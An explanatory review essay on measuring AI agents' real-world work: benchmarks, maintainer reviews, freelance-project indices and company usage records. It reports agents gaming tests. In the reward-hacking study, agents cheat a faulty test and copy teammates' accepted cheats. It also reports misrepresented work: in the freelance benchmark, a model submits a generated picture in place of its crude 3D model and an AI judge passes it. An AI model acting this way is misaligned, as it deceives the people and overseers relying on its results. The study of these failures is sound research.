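The power of voting comes from a simple piece of probability. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers are identical. If the wrong answer wins by a lead of k, there were k more wrong votes than right ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the right answer wins by k, and that sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

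1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99%, a single answer is wrong one time in a hundred, a vote with a lead of three about one time in a million, and a vote with a lead of four about one time in 96 million. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error would be practically zero without voting, 34% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate on single moves, so a lead of three was enough. Increasing the lead by one vote takes only a little more computing, and the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

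Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three cuts its success rate to 23%. The software must also recognize when two answers are the same. That is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two good replies to an angry client will rarely match word for word, so someone would have to judge which replies agree. The steps must also be small. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, a single call that makes a thousand moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so there would be almost no correct answers to vote for.

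The steps must also be separable, so that a short description of the current state contains everything the next call needs. In the disk puzzle, the position of the disks is enough. In the login repair, the description would have to include the old security complaint and the phone team's objections. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They consider tasks where the agent must work these out itself an open problem.

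The conditions can fail even in a puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces a side but none with 15. On a few moves in the 15-piece puzzle, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Restoring some context fixed this. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead so it could run into a contradiction and correct itself, and the software combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved every 15-piece puzzle. Isolating each step completely stops old errors from spreading, but it also removes the evidence an agent could use to notice them.

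### Groups of agents

Many systems divide a job among agents with different roles. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of such systems running on seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three broad groups of these failures: unclear roles or specifications, agents that misunderstand or lose track of each other, and poor checking of the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that covers an early version of Cemri and colleagues' study, reports that clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem.

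Cemri and colleagues expected better models to fall short too. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they reason that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. That is plausible, but classifying past failures can't test it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which builds a similar classification, notes that its method can miss problems in runs that came out right. Without data on those runs, researchers can't tell which behaviors cause failure.

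*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test was faulty, and code could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

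Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Agents may have taken the record as permission, but it also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

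The habit seemed to carry over mostly through the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. Models also differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and every task was built to tempt the agents, so the percentages don't indicate how often teams cheat in ordinary work. They do show that a team's error rate can be far higher than its members' rates when they are tested alone.

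### From laboratory tasks to work

It is hard to know how much these mechanisms matter outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' published notes on failed runs. They estimated that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates depend on judgement, because an agent that repeats the same useless search may be copying its own mistake or may not know what else to try.

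The experiments also leave out most decisions about what to do. The running sum and the Towers of Hanoi both came with a correct plan, and each step had one right answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that require more judgement, within long tasks where the better option depends on how later work turns out. Accuracy fell as the consequences lay further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2, even though both models reasoned longest about the hardest choices. Reasoning helped in the running-sum task because the model already had all the information it needed, whereas these choices depended on evidence that did not exist yet. Experienced people might also find such choices hard.

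## Agents' work judged by people who would use it

A program can check a running total or an airline booking, but it can't easily tell whether a colleague could use a piece of work without redoing much of it. Some researchers therefore give agents real or commissioned jobs and have the work judged by the maintainer of a software project, a professional in the field, or someone standing in for a client. This is called holistic scoring. Most benchmarks use algorithmic scoring, in which an automatic check decides. Scoring the same work both ways shows how much the automatic check misses.

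### Code that works but can't be merged

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 requests from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the tests the developers had written for these requests, and it passed them 38% of the time.

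That is close to the 41% that the half-life model predicts on tasks of 1.3 hours for an agent with a 50% time horizon of an hour. So these real requests were no harder for the agent than METR's benchmark tasks when a program marked the work.

METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and asked whether the project could merge them (add them to its official code) without substantial extra work. None was good enough. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for:

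| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the submissions that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed. But only four passed, so the fact that none of them was fit to merge is weaker evidence than it seems. If half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four were unfit.

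METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. If they are right, an agent whose submissions were all rejected could still save a developer about half an hour per request, minus the time spent instructing it and reading the result.

The two projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. Someone writing a script for private use might not care about documentation. METR used a basic scaffold, and thought instructions written for each project might have closed part of the gap.

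### How the same reviewers treated human code

The 2025 study did not show how people's work would have fared under the same standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) came closer to answering this. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the same projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches were written by people and which by models.

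The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR's averages imply that they accepted a little under 40% of the agents' test-passing patches. Dividing the agents' acceptance rate by the human rate, to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, puts the agents' adjusted rejection rate at a little under half, which METR describes as roughly half. This adjustment is uncertain because there were only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human code could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the agents' adjusted rejection rate between roughly 30% and just over 50%.

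So a good part of the raw rejection rate isn't due to the agents. A gap remains after the correction, but the comparison still favours people, because human developers usually revise their code in response to comments before a project merges it, while the agents had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code.

Maintainers' style preferences explain only part of the gap. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. When METR also counted as a success any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, about 85% of the human patches passed, but the agents' scores were still about half their test scores.

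The faults became milder with newer models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. This fits the theory that agents first learn what a program can grade, but it also suggests that they learn the rest later. It is unclear whether they learn it fast enough. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but that difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

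Commenters under a LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, objected that METR had not always tested the companies' flagship models and had stopped at Sonnet 4.5, just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers saw as a jump in quality. The objection fairly limits what the study can show about agents in late 2026, but it doesn't affect the finding that a pass on SWE-bench Verified overstated how much of the work was ready to use.

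Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to cover a wider range of work than software projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client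 $200.

The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass this vote. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

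At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The failures were usually obvious. About 46% of the results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and some had more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

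Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators judged consistently. This hardly matters for the first scores, because the faults described above were so obvious, but the evaluators' consistency will matter more as agents improve and more cases become close.

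In June 2026, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* presented the index as a new Scale AI benchmark. The best score by then was 4.17%, and Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI told the magazine, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." Within weeks, the best score jumped to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that score for Claude Fable 5 in July, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

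Some accounts give a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% in Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the initial figure covered only those.

#### An AI judge and a faked picture

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opens both results and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched the human ones, then tested it on two newer models. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did.

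GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this can happen. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model with no surface textures, but submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see how crude the model is, and agents are still bad at operating that kind of software.

The result matters for whether developers can train agents for open-ended tasks by having a second model grade their work. A model that grades older agents' work accurately may score newer agents' work, which looks better on the surface, far too highly.

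#### Length was not the obstacle

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

This doesn't fit the compounding theory well, at least as an explanation of differences between kinds of work. But the projects differ in so many other ways that length could still matter within one kind of work.

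### GDPval and the Berkeley benchmark

OpenAI's own test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month as the Remote Labor Index and gave much more favourable results. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They are based on work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and experts judge what the models produce. *GDPval* found that the best models were already approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and that scores were rising roughly linearly. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls that model state-of-the-art on professional work.

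Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to test agents on professional work without human judges. For *Agents' Last Exam*, they asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken days or weeks, and turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Scripts mark nearly all the work by comparing it with the expert's own result. An agent can earn partial credit on a task but passes it only with full marks.

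In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that Codex running GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate, 26.2%. A later version of the paper gives the rate as 24.0%, measured on a public sample of about 150 tasks. The same agent passed 38% of the tasks in the easiest group and none in the hardest.

Scripts grade the work in *Agents' Last Exam*, so Sun and colleagues had to exclude some of the work that people do. In their guidance for contributors, they reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", because there is no objective way to decide whether the game is good, and accept "reproduce this existing game", because a program can compare the two. The benchmark therefore tests long, specialised work with a known answer. Its jobs are similar to those in the Remote Labor Index, but no client or colleague decides whether the result is acceptable.

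Everyday tasks are easier for agents, but agents still need supervision on them. On ShellBench, published in November 2026, agents failed to fully complete about four in ten of these tasks.

### Why the scores differ so widely

The same model can score very differently on the benchmarks listed by Snorkel AI, another data company. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, GPT-6 Astra passes 16% of tasks that require building a financial model in a spreadsheet, 43% of the updated Berkeley exam and 68% of a set of scientific computing tasks, though the scaffolds may differ between tests.

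Part of the spread in results comes from how much work each task covers. The human patches in METR's maintainer study changed 17 lines of code on average. A project in the Remote Labor Index may call for drawings, a 3D model and rendered pictures that all have to show the same house. Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They say high scores on these tasks are better evidence that agents can help workers than that agents can finish whole projects.

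All-or-nothing marking widens the differences further. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the updated Berkeley exam, earns 77.4% of the available marks but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. If a job has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 92.5% of the time, it meets all ten only 46% of the time. Errors compound across requirements as well as steps, so a short job with many requirements can be as hard to get entirely right as a long one. The share of marks and the pass rate are both fair measures, and which one matters depends on whether the buyer can use partly correct work. An editor can use a report that is three-quarters right, but a machine shop can't use a cutting path that collides with the part.

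Agents are much better with text and code than with programs that people operate by mouse, so file types and tools matter. In the Berkeley sample, 34% of tasks are meant mainly for graphical software, but agents seldom used it and wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 by cause and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that agents lacked specialist knowledge more often than they made mistakes carrying out a sound plan. This is also evidence against random error as the main cause, at least for this model on this exam.

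The tests all supply plenty of context, in fairly similar amounts. METR chose requests that needed no private knowledge, and a Remote Labor Index brief contains everything the freelancer considered necessary. None of the tests would have included the manager's vague message about customers getting logged out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context on GDPval tasks improved the results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that progress on such benchmarks should correlate with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that agents could take over whole professions.

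Finally, human-level work earns different scores on different tests. In a head-to-head comparison, an agent as good as the expert wins about half the time. The Remote Labor Index uses one professional's finished work as the standard, so the original freelancer gets 100% by definition, but a second freelancer with the same brief might not. If the judges accepted the second freelancer's work as often as METR's maintainers accepted human patches, the second freelancer would score 68%, and Fable 5's 15.8% would be nearly a quarter of the human level instead of a sixth. The 68% comes from a different kind of work, so this only illustrates how much a missing human baseline can matter.

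### How fast the scores are rising

| Test | Model | Result published | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Opus 4.6 | by June 2026 | 4.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, first version | GPT-5.5 | June 2026, later revised | 24.0% |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, first version | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 30.6% |
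| *Agents' Last Exam*, first version | Claude Opus 5.5 | by November 2026 | 38.2% |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold in about eight months, doubling every three months. Another eight months at that pace would take it to 100%, so the doubling can't go on for long, however much the agents improve. The increase from six projects to 38 is a plainer description of the same progress.

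Changes to the test set-up, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, and to $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also switched to commercial scaffolds with more than 30 professional programs installed, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center published no score for an older model in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise each change produced. The 2.5% result probably understated what the agents of 2025 could have done in the new set-up. An employer may not care what caused the rise, since scaffolds and budgets are part of what agents can now do.

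Scores on the Berkeley exam have climbed more steadily, gaining 14 points in about five months. The 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and the 38.2% from the archived results on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. The top score on the updated version is higher, at 45.9%, but the tasks changed. Opus 5.5 scores about five points higher on the new version than on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra about eight.

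According to the July newsletter, OpenAI featured the exam prominently when it released GPT-5.6. Developers who advertise a score have a reason to train for it. To limit such training, Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of the tasks private.

### Strict judges, single attempts and interested sponsors

Holistic scores depend on the standard the judges apply, and the published ones mostly come from demanding settings. Someone who runs a small business may be happy with work that the maintainer of a famous software library would reject. One of the LessWrong commenters accepts everything an agent writes for a one-person project and deals with the problems later. The judges were lenient in some respects, though. METR asked its maintainers to overlook missing tests, and removed leftover debugging files before they saw the code. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent about 11 minutes on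 projects that had typically taken more than 11 hours, so they may well have missed faults that a client would find when using the work.

A stronger objection is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. If a freelancer's first draft lacked documentation, most clients would ask for it rather than reject the work. The critic in the July tests supplied some of that feedback, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved results, but most projects still failed. The Center says the critic was needed because agents are too optimistic about their own work. When a person has to give the feedback instead, it takes that person's time. These studies are a reasonable guide to how often agents succeed unassisted, which is what matters to someone who wants to delegate a job and not look at it again, but they understate how useful an agent is to someone willing to review its work and ask for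 changes.

Most of these tests also have sponsors with something to sell. OpenAI gains if its models look ready for professional work. Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell data and evaluations to companies that want better agents, so they gain if agents visibly fall short. Outsiders can inspect only part of the material: 220 tasks from GDPval, about a tenth of the Berkeley exam, and ten of the 240 freelance projects. But the sponsors have opposing incentives, and METR, which sells no agents, found the same kind of shortfall in code that had passed automatic tests. The sponsors' interests are a reason to distrust the exact percentages and the choice of tasks, but a weaker reason to doubt that work can pass an automatic check and still be unusable.

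## Usage records from AI companies

Researchers chose the tasks in all the tests described so far. AI companies have records of what people ask agents to do in their work, including requests that no tester would put in a benchmark. In 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the agents that its own researchers use. Naam's comparison with METR's time horizons, mentioned earlier, is based partly on those rates.

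### How OpenAI counts a success

According to its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and decide whether the coding agent succeeded. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build its computing systems. OpenAI also recorded whether the researcher intervened. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

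Requiring a clear outcome probably removes many of the most open-ended tasks. The logs can show whether a repaired script runs, but they may not show whether advice on which experiment to try next was good. The remaining tasks are likely to be tidier than the researchers' work as a whole, though messier than benchmark tasks.

By this method, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but agents needed a lot of steering. In the last six months of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

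OpenAI's second report, published on November 18, used an updated method and gave rates of unassisted success, meaning success without anyone stepping in. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands.

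| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

Task length affected success less than the compounding theory predicts. Under the half-life model, agents that complete 46% of the tasks in one length band should complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%.

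The kind of work mattered more. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is wrong to say that agents failed 75% of these coding tasks, because the 75% includes tasks they completed with some help.

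Monitoring is easy to specify, and if most training runs are healthy, an agent can often succeed by reporting that nothing is wrong. The low rate for inference code is more surprising. Programs can test such code for speed and correctness, so agents should do well on it if the theory that they do best on gradable work is right. Missing context may be a better explanation, because a company's serving software is private and closely fitted to its own hardware, and a model may have seen little like it in training.

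### What OpenAI's researchers think of the agents

The November report also included interviews and a survey. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

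Researchers value the agents highly, even though the agents complete fewer than half of longer tasks unaided. The survey asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

Researchers also can't watch most of what their agents do. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher each day. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but watching them could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes.

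Researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues for less help with some jobs. The company reported in September that fewer people were coming to several teams' office hours for fixing broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also declined. But high-level planning still made up a tiny share of the agents' output. People may not yet be using agents for all the planning they can do, but the pattern matches the interviews, in which researchers complained mostly about the agents' judgement.

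### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google has begun to publish similar data in the model card (a public description of a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on October 13, 2026. The 80% horizon is about nine minutes inside Google and about twelve at OpenAI, according to Naam's ratios. This agreement makes it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI explains the low figure, but both companies' records could share a flaw, such as including requests that nobody could fulfill.

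Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. To count as leading a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, with people supervising. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's index includes work that nobody gave to an agent, which lowers the figure, but it also counts tasks as Claude's when people intervened, which raises it. A company with excellent agents could therefore score low on this index because its staff rarely delegate. The rise from almost nothing in six months is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff delegate more than they did, but weaker evidence that they can let the agents work without intervening.

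### How Naam links the two scales

Naam compares 80% horizons. For the benchmark horizons, Naam uses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Forecasters use the ECI to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. They usually fit a line to the ECI scores and METR horizons of models that have both, then use that line to convert a new model's score into a horizon.

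For the best models on September 1, 2026, the conversion gives the 26.7 hours mentioned earlier, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

The ratio of 133 reflects both a difference between benchmarks and work and a difference between models. With matching models on both sides, the ratio for OpenAI was only 33, which implies that the models in OpenAI's records had an 80% horizon of about six and a half hours on benchmarks. The remaining factor of four comes from comparing those models with better ones.

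Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. If so, Anthropic's staff might get much longer stretches of unassisted work from their agents than OpenAI's staff do. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this lack of transparency irresponsible.

Another objection is that the index may be the wrong measure. Converting an index score into a horizon assumes that progress on many benchmarks translates into longer tasks at the same rate as before. The result is probably too high for the very best models, since METR's November results imply only seven to ten hours. For the models in OpenAI's records, however, the conversion gives six and a half hours, which is close to that range, so this objection hardly affects the ratio of 33.

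### Why a ratio of horizons exaggerates the gap

When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate difference in success rates produces a huge difference in horizons, so a horizon 33 times shorter does not necessarily mean a far less capable agent. If METR's working week is a 50% horizon, its curve predicts that agents will complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band. This gap in success rates is large, and it is much easier to interpret than a 33-fold or 133-fold difference in horizons.

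The 80% horizon is also very uncertain. The estimate calculated from OpenAI's two October rates is far below the two-to-eight-hour range that those rates cover. If success in the four-to-eight-hour band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, the horizon would have been 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

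At a 50% success rate, METR's figure of a working week is about 18 times OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours. This comparison is rough because the two figures may be for different models, but it avoids most of the extrapolation.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than would be expected from benchmarks. The 80% horizon also hardly moved from March to October, but the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time on benchmarks is 3.6 months, so at the 50% level progress at work was slower, but not dramatically so.

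### Requests that nobody could fulfil

The 50% and 80% horizons could move so differently if some requests fail however short they are. The impossible requests discussed earlier are one example. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke.

If a fixed share of requests fail regardless of length and the rest follow the half-life model, OpenAI's October rates would mean that this share is 40% and that agents have a half-life of about seven hours on the rest. Their 80% horizon on those remaining requests would be more than two hours. This model fits the two published rates just as well as the curve that gives 16 minutes, so the rates alone can't show which is right.

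Impossible requests probably don't make up the whole 40%, though. The same calculation for March gives 59%, and a better model still can't complete an impossible task. Unless researchers learned to make more sensible requests, about a third of the tasks that failed regardless in March must have been possible but beyond the agents of the time. Some of October's 40% were probably possible too, but the agent may have lacked a skill or a piece of local knowledge.

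Vague requests are harder to classify. An agent is not at fault for needing clarification if another researcher would also have had to ask what the request meant. But if that researcher would have known from last week's meeting, the request was possible and the agent lacked context. An employer who wants to delegate work as people normally describe it should count that missing context as a shortfall, since the benchmarks leave it out.

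### When a person steps in

In a benchmark, a run continues until the agent finishes, gives up or uses up its budget. At work, a researcher can step in at any time, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success. Statisticians call such observations censored, because nobody can know whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Counting them all as failures makes the success rate too low, but leaving them out would probably make it too high, because people are more likely to step in when a run is going badly.

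The effect could be large. In October, the unassisted success rate in the four-to-eight-hour band was 35%. If more than half of all successes in that band had still involved an intervention, the total success rate would have been over 70%. The true total was probably lower, since agents had improved and may have needed less help.

Interventions also happen for different reasons. A researcher may correct an agent's mistake, answer its question, or change the request after having a better idea. Only the first clearly means the agent failed. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Most employers would want an agent to ask. If the engineer's answer counts as an intervention, an agent that asks will score worse than one that deploys without permission.

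Still, as with the freelance projects, someone who wants to hand over a job and do something else needs the agent to succeed unassisted. So although the intervention objection is a strong reason not to count every task without unassisted success as a failure, it does little to undermine the claim that people can't yet leave agents alone with most half-day jobs.

### People delegate different work as agents improve

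A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but people change what they delegate to agents. OpenAI's June study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), found that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. That share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. It counts users who made such requests, whether or not the agent fulfilled them.

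OpenAI groups tasks by length, so a shift towards longer tasks doesn't in itself lower the success rates. But two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that between March and October agents went from 30% to 60% success on routine three-hour tasks, and from 5% to 30% on difficult ones. If difficult tasks meanwhile rose from a fifth to half of the three-hour tasks researchers delegated, the overall success rate for three-hour tasks would rise from 25% to 45%. With the original mix it would have reached 54%, so the records would understate the improvement.

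The bias can also overstate improvement. If an agent always completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, its users could raise its overall success rate from 23% to 46% by learning what it is good at and increasing the routine share of their requests from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. OpenAI warns that changes in what its researchers delegate may have affected its figures, EconoTimes reports. The growth in long requests makes a shift toward harder tasks more plausible than a shift toward easier ones, but that growth was among Codex users outside OpenAI, and the company's researchers may behave differently.

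Selection also affects the level of the success rates. Researchers do the work themselves when they expect agents to do it badly, so the records cover only tasks that seemed worth delegating. Agents would presumably succeed less often on a random sample of everything that OpenAI's researchers do. Naam's comparison includes only delegated work, so it may understate how far agents are from doing the whole job.

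### An AI judge, and whose hours

OpenAI uses an AI system to decide whether agents succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance projects was far too generous. Classifying is easier for OpenAI's system because it looks for tasks with a known outcome, but a task could still count as a success if a mistake surfaces a month later. If the classifier counts too many successes, the agents' true success rate was below 46%, and the gap is wider than Naam calculated. The classifier could also miss successes, for example when a researcher uses a result without confirming that it worked.

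Errors in the estimates of human time may matter more. OpenAI called the model's time estimates in its June study "directional rather than exact". Random errors mix short tasks with long ones in each band, so success appears to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, even if the agents behave the same.

The two estimates may also assume people with different experience. METR times newcomers to a project. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, and a classifier that reads a researcher's session may well estimate the time for someone who already knows the code. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the classifier does assume someone who knows the code, twelve minutes of work would take a newcomer between one hour and three and a half hours, and the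 model-matched ratio of 33 would fall to between about 2 and 7.

That correction depends on a small set of repairs at one organisation and a guess about the classifier. But no other single objection could shrink the gap as much, and OpenAI could settle it by having people do some of the tasks.

### What would make the two measures comparable

The easiest way to check the estimates of time and success from OpenAI's classifier would be to run it on METR's records. METR has timed people on many of its tasks and knows which runs passed, so the comparison would show whether the estimates are too high or too low. However, METR's tasks are more clearly defined than office work, so a classifier that does well on them might still make mistakes on vaguer requests.

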